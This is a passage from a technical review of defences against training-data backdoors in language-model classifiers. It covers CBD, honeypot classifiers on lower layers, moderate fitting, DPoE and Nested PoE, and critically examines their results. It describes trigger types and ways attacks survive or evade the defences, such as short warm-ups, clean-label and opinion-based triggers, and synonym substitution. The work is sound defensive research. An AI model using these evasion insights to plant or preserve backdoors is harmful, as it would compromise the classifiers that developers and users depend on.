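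*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) directly tests the effect of the biased model's training length for classifiers built on pre-trained encoders, which may themselves contain a backdoor. As the biased model trained for more epochs, the main model's ASR and clean accuracy both fell steadily. The paper concludes that clean and poisoned features are entangled in the representations, so removing what the two models share damages both kinds of features. It finds no consistent evidence that backdoor features are easier to learn than clean ones. The result may not carry over to the original setting, because a pre-trained encoder already supplies useful features for the real task, which removes much of the head start a trigger has when a network trains from scratch.

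If the same trade-off occurs elsewhere, the way researchers tune CBD affects how it ranks against other defences. Zhao and Wressnegger tried several training lengths for their comparison and kept the run with the highest clean accuracy. Where accuracy and ASR fall together, choosing the most accurate run also means choosing one with a higher ASR.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CBD against an attack designed to slow the learning of the trigger. They added faint noise to the poisoned images and optimised it to keep their loss high on a model trained for that purpose. The attack raised the ASR under CBD from 1.1% to 4.3% for BadNets and from 1.2% to 3.8% for Trojan, and by less for Blend and WaNet. They think the noise mostly lost its effect because the defender's models started from different random parameters. If so, the biased model still learned the trigger early, and the experiment doesn't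 show how well CBD would work against a trigger learned late.

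## The honeypot classifier in the lower layers of a language model

CBD weakens its biased model by stopping its training early, which works only if the model learns the trigger before the task. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the information available to the biased model. It attaches a small classifier, called a honeypot, to one of the first layers of a pre-trained language model. The features in that layer are enough to detect the triggers tested but contain little about the meaning of a sentence, so the honeypot can learn little besides the backdoor. The method excludes samples that the honeypot fits well from the main model's training, and the developer removes the honeypot afterwards.

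### What the lower layers contain

RoBERTa-base passes a sentence through twelve layers, each of which computes a new representation of every token from the previous layer's output. Earlier studies of BERT found information about words and phrases mostly in the lower layers, grammar in the lower and middle layers, and meaning in the higher ones. To find out where triggers show up, Tang and colleagues poisoned 5% of SST-2, either by inserting the meaningless token "bb" or by rewriting sentences in the style of the Bible. They then froze RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier, or probe, on the output of one layer at a time. Each probe had one transformer layer and a final layer that made the prediction.

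Probes on layers 0 to 4 reached a very low validation loss on poisoned samples with either trigger, while their loss on clean samples stayed much higher. With the word trigger, the probes on layers 1 and 4 overfitted the poisoned samples within 300 training steps. When Tang and colleagues plotted the probe's representations at layer 1, the poisoned samples formed a separate cluster, but positive and negative sentences overlapped.

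For the word trigger, the poisoned samples were also separate from the clean ones in the plots for all the higher layers. A classifier attached to those layers could therefore recognise the trigger too, but it could also learn to judge sentiment, because the higher layers contain information about sentiment that the lower layers lack. The evidence comes from one text dataset, one language model and two kinds of trigger. Tang and colleagues didn't probe for the syntactic template, so the claim that the lower layers capture that trigger relies on the older findings about where BERT represents grammar.

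### How the honeypot steers the main model

The honeypot has the same design as the probes and takes its input from layer 1. It trains with generalized cross-entropy at $q = 0.5$, which reduces the influence of samples the honeypot fits poorly. In the lower layers, these are mostly clean samples, so the loss makes the honeypot rely even more on the trigger.

The main model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but only on some of the samples. To select them, the method compares the two models' losses:

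$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{honeypot}}(x)}{\overline{\text{CE}}_{\text{main}}(x)}.$$

$W$ is the honeypot's current loss on the sample divided by the main model's loss averaged over the last 100 training steps. The sample counts fully in training the main model if $W$ is above a threshold $c$, normally 0.1, and has no effect if $W$ is below it.

Learning from Failure weights each sample by $W/(1+W)$, which uses the same ratio apart from the averaging. A sample with a $W$ of 0.1 would still get a weight of about 0.09. These small weights can add up over many poisoned samples, whereas the threshold gives every poisoned sample it catches a weight of zero.

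Training lasts ten epochs. The first is a warm-up for the honeypot, and the main model starts learning in the second. The following table uses invented losses to show how $W$ then changes in a dirty-label attack on a two-class task.

| Stage | Kind of sample | Honeypot's loss | Main model's loss | $W$ | Main model trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | Poisoned | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.03 | No |
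| After warm-up | Clean | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Later | Poisoned | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.007 | No |
| Later | Clean | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | Yes |

The gap in $W$ between clean and poisoned samples widens without further intervention. As the main model learns from clean samples, its loss on them falls and their $W$ rises. The content of a poisoned review contradicts its label, so a main model that classifies reviews accurately by content has a high loss on the poisoned review, and the review's $W$ falls further. Tang and colleagues measured $W$ during training with the word trigger. After 500 steps, it was clearly lower for poisoned samples, and it kept rising for clean ones after the warm-up.

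This explanation requires a separate average for each sample, or at least for each kind of sample. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, 100 steps with batches of 32 cover 3,200 samples, less than one pass through SST-2, so most samples would appear in the window once or not at all. If the average instead runs over all recent samples, poisoned and clean samples have the same denominator, and $W$ rises for both as the main model improves. The poisoned samples would limit this rise, because at a 5% poison rate and a loss of 3, they alone keep the average at 0.15 or higher. Any sample with a honeypot loss below 0.015 would then stay under the threshold. The defence could still work, but it would depend more on how completely the honeypot had learned the trigger.

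### Moderate fitting and the opposite order of learning

The full language model doesn't learn the trigger before the real task. When Tang and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning to RoBERTa, only 2.1% to 15.6% of the samples it isolated were poisoned, depending on the settings, compared with 100% for a patch trigger in the 2021 image experiments. The final ASR was 67% to 91% for word and sentence triggers on SST-2 and IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. Tang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers already contain information about meaning from pre-training, which makes the real task easier to learn than the backdoor.

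In 2022, Zhu, Qin and colleagues, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, based a defence on the order in which a model learns the task and the trigger. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on poisoned data, the model mainly learned the task in a moderate-fitting stage, then learned the trigger as well in an overfitting stage. A defender who keeps the model in the moderate-fitting stage should get an accurate classifier with a weak backdoor or none. Zhu and colleagues tried to do this by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate, or reducing the model's capacity.

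To reduce capacity, they started from parameter-efficient tuning, which leaves the pre-trained model unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters. Two common versions, LoRA and Adapter, didn't protect well against backdoors under normal settings. Zhu and colleagues therefore joined all the added parameters into one long vector $V$ and produced it with a small network:

$$V = P_2\big(\sigma(P_1(E))\big).$$

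Here $E$ is a trainable input, $P_1$ compresses it to a few numbers, $\sigma$ is an activation function and $P_2$ expands the result to the length of $V$. The number of values between $P_1$ and $P_2$ is the bottleneck dimension, which can be as low as 1. With Adapter on SST-2, reducing the bottleneck dimension from 32 to 4 lowered the ASR of the word trigger from 97.15% to 8.11%. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

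Zhu and colleagues attribute this result to the model's reduced capacity, but the formula doesn't restrict which parameters the model can end up with. $V$ is a single vector that doesn't depend on the input text, and $P_2$ is fully trainable, so even with a bottleneck of one number, $P_2$ could multiply that number by the values needed to produce any $V$. A narrow bottleneck may instead work by slowing training, because each entry of $V$ is then a sum of fewer trainable terms. If so, all three versions of moderate fitting protect the model in much the same way, by making it learn less from the data.

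Moderate fitting was less effective against other triggers. Training for one epoch instead of 15 reduced the ASR of an inserted sentence from 100% to 35.20%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.62% to 90.77%. For the syntactic template on AG News, fewer epochs or a lower learning rate hardly reduced the ASR. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases change news items so much that the model learns this trigger easily. With a bottleneck of 1, raising the poison rate from 10% to 20% increased the ASR of the template on SST-2 from 42.11% to 65.90%.

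The method can also suppress rare but legitimate patterns. Zhu and colleagues mixed 464 news items from AG News into the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 and trained one model to do both tasks. Lowering the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ reduced accuracy on film reviews from 94.23% to 91.93% and on news from 93.05% to 69.13%. A model trained on data with a small number of examples in a second language might lose accuracy on those examples in the same way.

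Moderate fitting assumes that the model learns the task before the trigger, and the honeypot defence assumes the reverse. Both assumptions can be true of RoBERTa because they concern different parts of it. The whole model starts with good features for judging sentiment, so it learns sentiment first. A classifier on layer 1 has only features close to the surface of the text, which make the trigger easier to learn. Whether a trigger is a shortcut therefore depends on the features a classifier starts with. This also helps to explain why a loss curve from an image network trained from scratch doesn't predict what happens in a pre-trained language model.

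### Results on four kinds of trigger

Tang and colleagues compared the honeypot with five other defences on RoBERTa-base. BKI deletes training samples that contain suspected trigger words. STRIP and RAP were designed to detect triggered inputs by altering a text and observing how the prediction changes. Tang and colleagues applied STRIP, RAP and ONION to the training data. Each result is an average over three runs, each with a randomly chosen target class.

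| Results on SST-2 (%) | ASR, word | ASR, inserted sentence | ASR, Bible style | ASR, syntactic template | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.35 |
| BKI | 86.37 | 100.00 | 99.28 | 100.00 | 94.01 |
| ONION | 21.86 | 91.35 | 98.50 | 100.00 | 93.43 |
| RAP | 82.23 | 92.21 | 77.93 | 78.75 | 93.02 |
| STRIP | 98.22 | 100.00 | 75.92 | 62.25 | 93.74 |
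| Moderate fitting | 16.35 | 52.15 | 60.52 | 59.11 | 92.50 |
| Honeypot | 6.56 | 7.71 | 20.87 | 22.90 | 93.15 |

The honeypot had the lowest ASR for every trigger. Its advantage over moderate fitting was largest for the inserted sentence, which the lower layers should reveal almost as clearly as a single word. Results were similar on IMDB, with an ASR of 5.60% for the word trigger and 22.70% for the template. On OLID, the ASR was 11.45% for the word trigger but still 29.18% for the style trigger and 28.40% for the syntactic trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points on SST-2, 0.6 on IMDB and 1.8 on OLID.

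Moderate fitting performed better in its original paper, where the ASR was 7.89% for the word trigger and about 42% for each of the other three. Zhu and colleagues used a narrow bottleneck against the sentence and syntactic triggers, but a low learning rate against the style trigger. A real defender couldn't match the version to the trigger without knowing the trigger. Tang and colleagues ran the competing defences with the default settings of a public code library. The attacks also differed in strength. Without a defence, the style attack's ASR was about 86% in the earlier paper and 100% in the later one. Even in its original paper, moderate fitting had a much higher ASR than the honeypot for the sentence, style and syntactic triggers.

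For style and syntactic triggers, it's harder to tell how much of the backdoor survives the honeypot, because Tang and colleagues don't report the ASR of a model trained on clean data. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) argue that the trigger isn't the main reason these attacks succeed so often, so researchers have overestimated them as backdoors. If they are right, some of the remaining 20% to 23% ASR may come from damage to the text rather than from the backdoor.

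The results for different models fit this explanation. On SST-2, the average ASR over the four triggers was 18.44% for BERT-base, 15.87% for BERT-large, 14.51% for RoBERTa-base and 12.72% for RoBERTa-large. Clean accuracy rose in the same order, from 89.35% to 94.37%, so the better classifiers may have made fewer mistakes on the altered sentences. A stronger language model might also separate shallow features from meaning more cleanly. Only a clean-data baseline for each model could distinguish the two explanations.

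### Choosing the layer, the threshold and the warm-up

The defence weakens when the honeypot moves out of the lower layers. With word triggers on SST-2 and IMDB, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 10% when the honeypot read from any of layers 0 to 3, but rose noticeably at layers 4 to 6. The probing experiment found a large difference in loss between poisoned and clean samples even at layer 4, so a good probing result doesn't guarantee a good defence. The ASR may rise because better features let the honeypot start to learn sentiment, in which case generalized cross-entropy would downweight the poisoned samples.

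The threshold has a fairly narrow range of good values, though the range was the same for both datasets that Tang and colleagues tested.

| Threshold $c$ | SST-2, clean accuracy (%) | SST-2, ASR (%) | IMDB, clean accuracy (%) | IMDB, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.57 | 34.57 | 93.37 | 46.32 |
| 0.1 | 93.71 | 6.52 | 93.72 | 5.60 |
| 0.2 | 93.32 | 6.34 | 93.01 | 6.99 |
| 0.4 | 83.54 | 13.42 | 87.34 | 18.56 |
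| 0.8 | 67.10 | 30.28 | 63.11 | 34.75 |

With a threshold of 0.05, some poisoned samples exceed it and the main model learns from them. At 0.8, the method discards so many clean samples that the model no longer learns the task. The high ASR in the last row probably comes from general misclassification rather than a backdoor, since a two-class model that is wrong on about a third of ordinary inputs will also give the target label to about a third of triggered ones.

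A defender would notice a threshold that is too high because accuracy collapses, but one that is too low causes no such collapse. On SST-2, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced clean accuracy by only 0.14 points but made the ASR five times as high. A defender who can't measure the ASR would be safest raising the threshold until accuracy starts to fall, then lowering it slightly. This requires a reliable measure of accuracy, which poisoned samples in the held-out data would distort.

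The length of the warm-up has an even sharper effect. On SST-2 with a word trigger, the ASR was 100% after a warm-up of 100 or 200 steps and 8.64% after 400. On IMDB it fell from 100% at 100 steps to 7.62% at 200. The change is probably this sudden because the feedback between the two models can also help the attacker. If the honeypot hasn't learned the trigger when the main model starts training, poisoned samples pass the threshold. The main model then begins to learn the backdoor, which lowers its loss on those samples and raises their $W$. Clean accuracy was as good after the short warm-ups as after the longer ones, so measuring it would again not reveal the problem. The default warm-up of a full epoch leaves a wide margin on these datasets, but a smaller dataset or a rarer trigger would reduce it.

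Raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.7 made the honeypot learn the poisoned samples faster and kept its loss on clean samples higher. Very large values made training unstable, so Tang and colleagues settled on 0.5. They also tested smoother functions of $W - c$ in place of the hard threshold. The ASR of the word trigger was 6.56% with the hard threshold, 6.83% with a sigmoid and 6.77% with a straight line capped at 1.

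The sigmoid result is surprising because a standard sigmoid of $W - 0.1$ is 0.475 when $W$ is zero, so even a perfectly identified poisoned sample would keep almost half its weight. A clean sample with a $W$ of 1 would get a weight of 0.71. That difference is far too small to prevent a backdoor that survives large cuts in the number of poisoned samples. The experiment probably used a much steeper function than the formula describes, so implementing the formula as written may not give the same protection.

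Varying the poison rate from 2.5% to 12.5% made little difference for the word trigger on SST-2, where the ASR stayed between 6.30% and 7.81%. For the style trigger, the paper's text reports an ASR consistently below 15%, but its table lists 23.95% at a 7.5% poison rate and 28.70% at 12.5%, and the main result was 20.87%. Clean accuracy at the 12.5% rate was 90.90%, about three points below an undefended model's. The honeypot still weakened the style attack considerably, but less than the text suggests. Tang and colleagues also tested three strategies from an earlier study that make the trigger harder for the honeypot to learn. With a sentence trigger, the ASR was at most 24.90%, even when the strategies were combined.

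The method was also tested on images, using a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and a version of CIFAR-10 with faint triggers. The early layers again contained enough information to detect the triggers but not enough to classify the images. With the honeypot at the first pooling layer, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 8.81% for a white square and 10.81% for a black line, and clean accuracy rose by almost one percentage point. How much of the backdoor remained depends on whether the test included images from the target class. If it excluded them, a model with no backdoor and 92% accuracy would have an ASR of about 1%, so some of the backdoor remained. If it included them, an ASR of about 10% would be normal, so the defence worked almost perfectly. In the same network, moderate fitting gave some protection against a patch trigger but none against a pattern blended into the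 whole image.

All of these triggers leave traces that an early layer can detect. Tang and colleagues say this is inevitable for existing text triggers, because each one changes words, phrases or grammar. An attacker could instead relabel all reviews that express a particular opinion, whatever their wording. The trigger would then be as hard for the lower layers to detect as sentiment, and the honeypot would have no easier rule to learn.

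## Product of experts: DPoE and Nested PoE

Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), which Liu and colleagues proposed for text classifiers in 2023, builds a biased model from the lower layers of a language model, as the honeypot defence does. It multiplies the biased and main models' predictions and trains both models on the result, so the main model has little to learn wherever the biased model already predicts the label. The honeypot defence instead sorts training samples into those the main model learns from and those it ignores. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, extended DPoE to datasets that contain several kinds of trigger at once. When they ran DPoE for comparison, it failed against a trigger that it had stopped in the original paper, even though the two papers share two authors.

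### One prediction from two models

The biased model in DPoE, called the trigger-only model, uses only the first few layers of the main model's architecture. Liu and colleagues expect such a shallow network to learn a trigger more easily than the meaning of a sentence. They cite Anti-Backdoor Learning and CBD in support, although both studies measured image networks.

Write $m_k$ for the main model's probability of class $k$ and $b_k$ for the trigger-only model's. DPoE combines them into

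$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log m + \beta \log b), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{m_k\, b_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j m_j\, b_j^{\,\beta}}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the trigger-only model counts in the combined prediction. With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary product of experts, in which the main model learns from the error of the combined prediction. Suppose the main model gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 and the trigger-only model gives the target label 0.9. The combined probability of the target label is 0.75 at $\beta = 0.5$, 0.90 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.988 at $\beta = 2$, so the push on the main model towards that label falls from 0.25 to 0.10 to 0.012.

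A high $\beta$ also weakens what the main model learns from clean text. If the trigger-only model assigns probability 0.7 to a clean review's correct label because the review contains a word like "dreadful", the training push on the main model towards that label is 0.30 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.16 at $\beta = 2$. The paper's justification of the method ignores this effect by assuming that the trigger-only model gives every class the same probability when there is no trigger. In that ideal case, the main model learns exactly as much from clean samples as it would in ordinary training.

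Training minimises the cross-entropy of $\hat{p}$ and updates both models. The gradient on the trigger-only model's logits is

$$\beta\,\big(\hat{p}_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\big),$$

which is the main model's gradient multiplied by $\beta$. The loss therefore doesn't determine which model learns the trigger. If the trigger-only model learns it first, the pair makes almost no error on poisoned samples and the main model has little reason to learn it. If the main model is faster, the trigger-only model has little reason to learn it. CBD avoids this race by training its biased model beforehand and freezing it, and the honeypot has a warm-up. DPoE trains both models simultaneously and relies on the shallower network to win, perhaps helped by a $\beta$ above 1. The developer then discards the trigger-only model and uses the main model alone.

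### Why flipped labels need separate treatment

DPoE adapts its product of experts from research on dataset bias, where the labels are usually right. If a photograph of a duck on water keeps slightly too much weight in training, the main model still learns something true about ducks. But any gradient that the product leaves on a poisoned sample does harm. A model trained on a poisoned review learns something false, either that "cf" means "positive" or that scathing prose does.

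In the film-review example, if the main model gave each class a probability of 0.5, the 500 poisoned reviews would push it towards the target label with a total strength of 250 under ordinary training. Adding a trigger-only model that gives the target label a probability of 0.98, with $\beta = 1$, reduces the total to 10. Liu and colleagues tried four denoising methods, developed for training on data with wrong labels, to reduce the effect of the remaining push.

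Re-weighting is the only one of the four that tries to tell poisoned samples from clean ones. It multiplies each sample's loss by

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 - b_y & \text{if } b_y > \gamma,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $b_y$ is the trigger-only model's probability for the label in the dataset and $\gamma$ is a threshold. At $b_y = 0.98$, the total push in the example falls again, from 10 to 0.2. The threshold spares clean samples on which the trigger-only model is only moderately confident. But the weight applies to the loss of the pair, so it also slows the trigger-only model's own learning once its confidence passes $\gamma$.

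Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one. With a smoothing of 0.1 and two classes, the training target becomes 0.95 for the given label and 0.05 for the other. Smoothing the labels for the combined prediction also helps the defender. When a confident trigger-only model brings that prediction to 0.98, it exceeds the 0.95 target, and the gradient slightly lowers the main model's score for the attacker's label.

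R-Drop uses dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It passes each text through the main model twice, with different parts switched off, and adds a penalty when the two predictions differ:

$$L = \text{CE}(\hat{p}) + \alpha\, \text{KL}\big(m^{(1)}\,\|\,m^{(2)}\big).$$

R-Drop should help more against memorised noise than against an established backdoor. A model that has memorised the wrong label of one review probably depends on a fragile combination of features, so its two predictions should often disagree. But if the model has learned the trigger well, it would predict the target label both times, and R-Drop would not penalise it.

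Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss in which the label and the prediction swap roles. For a single given label, this extra loss is a constant times $1 - \hat{p}_y$. This is the mean absolute error, which generalized cross-entropy also approaches at $q = 1$, and it limits how much one wrong label can add to the loss.

### Results for BERT

The first version of the paper, from 2023, tested only re-weighting, and only on SST-2. Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base for three epochs on data poisoned with rare words, an inserted sentence or the syntactic template. They also proposed a mixed attack, in which each poisoned sample carries one of the three triggers, chosen at random.

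| SST-2, DPoE with re-weighting (%) | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic template | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| ASR without defence | 97.81 | 99.78 | 95.83 | 92.77 |
| ASR with DPoE | 13.93 | 21.16 | 21.71 | 25.98 |
| ASR of a model trained on clean data | 11.18 | 21.93 | 25.22 | 19.44 |
| Clean accuracy without defence | 90.94 | 91.32 | 89.73 | 90.50 |
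| Clean accuracy with DPoE | 90.72 | 90.77 | 88.69 | 90.12 |

For single triggers, the ASR ends up within three points of a clean model's or below it. For the mixed attack, the ASR stays 6.5 points above the clean model's, the largest gap in the table. Clean accuracy falls by about one point at most.

Liu and colleagues' 2024 version covers three tasks and adds classification with Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base. It also compares the denoising methods. Against the syntactic template on SST-2, a product of experts without denoising reduced BERT's ASR from 95.83% to 29.06%. With R-Drop, ASR fell to 23.03%, and with re-weighting it fell to 14.69%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the product itself, which left ASR only about four points above the floor in the table.

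The results for re-weighting varied between the two versions. It left an ASR of 21.71% against this attack in the first version and 14.69% in the second, although the ASR without a defence was 95.83% in both. The procedure for choosing settings also changed between the versions, which may account for the difference.

On unpoisoned data, where the trigger-only model has no trigger to learn, DPoE did no noticeable harm:

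| Clean accuracy after training on clean data (%) | SST-2 | OffensEval (offensive tweets) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.16 | 83.47 | 94.49 |
| Product of experts without denoising | 91.27 | 83.29 | 94.32 |
| With R-Drop | 91.76 | 85.10 | 94.37 |
| With label smoothing | 91.49 | 83.70 | 94.41 |
| With re-weighting | 91.54 | 83.93 | 94.21 |
| With symmetric cross-entropy | 91.43 | 84.98 | 94.89 |

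Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger-only model learns superficial cues instead of the trigger, and that this makes the main model more accurate and robust. The second row gives little support for this, since the product alone changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction. The larger gains appeared only with denoising, so they probably come from regularisation. Still, DPoE avoided Learning from Failure's large loss of accuracy on unbiased data.

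### Tuning on a pseudo development set

DPoE requires choosing several settings, including the number of layers in the trigger-only model, the strength of the denoising, and $\beta$. Researchers make such choices using a development set, a part of the data held back for this purpose. A defender without clean data or knowledge of the trigger has no suitable development set, so Liu and colleagues build a substitute from the poisoned training data.

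After training both models, the defender collects the samples whose given label the trigger-only model predicts with high confidence, for example above 0.9. If that model relies on the trigger as intended, most of these samples contain it. The high threshold misses many poisoned samples, but keeping clean samples out of the set matters more than finding every poisoned one. A good main model should predict different labels for the samples in this set, because the attacker chose the given ones.

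Let $\alpha_p$ be the share of poisoned samples in the set. The main model's accuracy on the set is then

$$\text{asr}_p = (1 - \alpha_p)\,\text{acc} + \alpha_p\,\text{asr},$$

where acc is its true clean accuracy and asr its true attack success rate. With $\alpha_p = 0.9$ and a clean accuracy of 90%, a fully backdoored model scores 99% on the set and a model with an ASR of 20% scores 27%, so the defender can easily tell them apart. With $\alpha_p = 0.3$, the scores are 93% and 69%. The measure is thus most reliable when the defence already works, and it becomes vaguer as the trigger-only model gets worse. The formula also treats the selected samples as typical ones, although the selection favours clean reviews with obvious wording.

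A model that has learned nothing would also get a low score, because its predictions would differ from many labels, so the first version of the paper also required high accuracy on the whole poisoned training set. At a 20% poison rate, this requirement favours backdoored models. If both models have 90% clean accuracy, a fully backdoored model would get 92% of the training labels right, compared with 76% for a model with an ASR of 20%. Liu and colleagues neglected the effect of poisoned samples on accuracy because typical poison rates are 5% to 10%, but two of their four attacks used 20%. The final version removes most of the problem by measuring accuracy on a second selected set that should contain almost no poisoned samples.

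Selection can also use the main model's confidence. As Graf and colleagues describe it, a sample counts as poisoned if the trigger-only model is confident about its label and the main model isn't. This excludes easy clean reviews, about which both models are confident. However, the evaluation is circular if the defender scores the same main model that helped select the set. In a two-class task, a model that gives a label a probability below 0.5 predicts the other class, so if the cut-off for the main model is 0.5 or lower, its accuracy on the set is zero whatever the settings.

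The size of the set is then more informative than the accuracy. Graf and colleagues add it to the procedure as the detected poison rate:

$$d = \frac{\big|\{\,i : m_{i,y_i} < R \;\text{ and }\; b_{i,y_i} > B\,\}\big|}{|D|}.$$

Here $R$ and $B$ are the two confidence thresholds and $D$ is the training set. Suppose 5% of the samples carry a rare word, 5% a sentence and 10% the syntactic template. If the trigger-only model learns just the rare word, the selected set contains only those samples, and the main model looks perfectly protected. But $d$ is about 5%, whereas it would be about 20% with settings that catch all three triggers. A defender who compares settings can notice the gap without knowing the poison rate. A main model that has learned the task badly would also raise $d$, because it lacks confidence on clean samples too.

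Both versions of the selection rely on poisoned samples having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, each poisoned sample's content matches its label, so a main model without a backdoor is confident in that label and the detected poison rate stays near zero. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes clean-label attacks on text as harder to carry out and less studied than label-flipping attacks. DPoE's experiments don't include a clean-label attack.

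### Several trigger-only models and a gate

A rare word is visible in a single token, but a writing style extends over a whole sentence. Graf and colleagues argue that one shallow model may be unable to learn both when they occur in the same dataset. Their method, Nested Product of Experts (Nested PoE), uses four trigger-only models and a small gate network that assigns each of them a share for every text. The combined prediction is

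$$q = \sum_{j=1}^{4} g^j \log b^j, \qquad \hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log m + \beta\, q),$$

where $b^j$ is the prediction of trigger-only model $j$ and the shares $g^j$ add up to one. All the models and the gate train together, and only the main model remains afterwards.

The gate has to send each text to the right trigger-only model because averaging log-probabilities weakens a single confident prediction. Suppose one of the four trigger-only models gives the target label a probability of 0.98, while the other three and the main model give it 0.5. With equal shares and $\beta = 1$, the combined probability is only 0.73, and the push on the main model is 0.27. If the gate gives the confident model a share of 0.97, the combined probability rises to 0.98 and the push falls to 0.02.

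To give the trigger-only models different specialities, the defender trains each of them in advance on one of four types of trigger: rare words, inserted sentences, syntactic templates or writing styles. For each model, the defender inserts a trigger of that type into part of a small clean subset of the data and trains the model to tell altered texts from unaltered ones. The defender picks the specific triggers without knowing the attacker's, so each model has to transfer what it learned to a different trigger of the same type.

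### How much of the bias is still unknown

Pre-training makes these methods less attractive because the defender starts with a list of trigger types, though they still don't know the attacker's trigger, the target label or which samples are poisoned. Z-defence also relies on a list, and synonym substitution defeated it. A learned detector is more flexible than a count, but in principle it could also miss a new type of trigger.

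Graf and colleagues' results can't show how serious this gap is, because whenever they used pre-training, they pre-trained at least one trigger-only model on the attacker's trigger type. In some experiments, they left style triggers out of both the pre-training and the attacks. Testing the same four specialists against synonym substitution would have been more informative about unknown triggers.

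Graf and colleagues also assume that the defender can manually select a clean subset, which they use for pre-training and for measuring the main model's clean accuracy during tuning. This is realistic for a dirty-label attack, because someone who reads a poisoned review can see that its label is wrong. But in a clean-label attack with a syntactic or style trigger, even a careful reader might notice nothing wrong and put poisoned samples in the clean subset.

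DPoE needs no such subset, so a direct comparison of the two methods isn't fair. A defender with clean data could also use it to tune DPoE better, or to run other defences such as DAN, which came close to the best results in He and colleagues' 2023 comparison.

### Two very different results for DPoE

Graf and colleagues used BERT-base to compare the methods on SST-2, OffensEval and TREC, which has about 5,500 training questions in six categories. They poisoned 5% of the samples when the trigger was rare words or a sentence, and 20% when it was the syntactic template or a style. In the mixture of three triggers, 20% of the samples are poisoned, half of them with the syntactic template. The mixture of four adds another 10% in the chosen style.

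| ASR (%) | No defence | Model trained on clean data | DPoE, new run | Nested PoE | Nested PoE without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, syntactic | 95.6 | 27.2 | 90.6 | 40.0 | 12.9 |
| SST-2, style | 86.4 | 17.4 | 85.1 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| SST-2, three mixed | 94.8 | 17.5 | 34.6 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| SST-2, four mixed | 90.0 | 16.8 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 69.0 |
| OffensEval, syntactic | 98.1 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
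| OffensEval, style | 84.1 | 0.8 | 82.7 | 0.6 | 48.5 |
| OffensEval, three mixed | 98.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| OffensEval, four mixed | 90.8 | 1.0 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 34.9 |
| TREC, syntactic | 100.0 | 3.9 | 87.2 | 4.2 | 99.8 |
| TREC, style | 59.6 | 2.0 | 58.1 | 28.8 | 57.9 |
| TREC, three mixed | 100.0 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 76.8 |
| TREC, four mixed | 86.2 | 6.4 | 85.2 | 10.8 | 70.2 |

Nested PoE had a lower ASR than the new run of DPoE in every row, and also against rare words and inserted sentences on all three datasets. But the new run's 90.6% for DPoE against the syntactic template on SST-2 is hard to believe, because the original paper reported 23.03% and both used R-Drop. If the original figure is right, DPoE did better there than Nested PoE, which got 40.0%.

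The main features of the setup don't explain the difference. Both papers use BERT-base, SST-2, a 20% poison rate and the same type of attack, which succeeded 95.8% of the time without a defence in one paper and 95.6% in the other. The figures for four other defences (ONION, BKI, STRIP and RAP) are identical in both papers on SST-2 and OffensEval, which suggests that Graf and colleagues reused the earlier results, but they reimplemented DPoE themselves. Their version did no worse than the original on easier triggers, with an ASR of 9.3% for rare words and 12.5% for the inserted sentence.

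The original paper didn't test style triggers, so the 85.1% on SST-2 doesn't conflict with any earlier figure. DPoE barely weakened the attack on that dataset, and it did no better on OffensEval or TREC.

The mixtures provide evidence that a single shallow model can learn a grammatical template, so the syntactic result may have another explanation. Half of the test inputs in the three-trigger mixture contain the template, so even if every successful attack came from those inputs, the template's own ASR could be at most twice the overall figure. That is at most 29% on TREC and 69% on SST-2, compared with 87.2% and 90.6% when the template was the only trigger. The same reimplementation therefore handled the template better at half the poison rate and with two other triggers to learn, although the template was still fully effective on TREC without a defence. On OffensEval, the reimplementation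 stopped the template almost completely at the full poison rate.

Results that vary this much between similar conditions look more like a problem of tuning or stability than of capacity. The outcome could depend on which model learns the template first. If the main model does, the trigger-only model gets almost no gradient from the poisoned samples and the defence has almost no effect, which would fit an ASR of 90.6% compared with 95.6% undefended. The honeypot defence failed just as abruptly when its warm-up was too short. Nobody has tested this explanation for DPoE, but plotting each model's loss on the poisoned samples during training would be a simple test.

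Several choices could have determined which model learned first. The original paper says only that the trigger-only model uses "the first several layers" of the network, and in the code Liu and colleagues released, the user sets the training parameters in a script. Graf and colleagues' paper doesn't describe how they tuned DPoE or say whether they used the original pseudo development set or their own version with the detected poison rate. It also gives a single number for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

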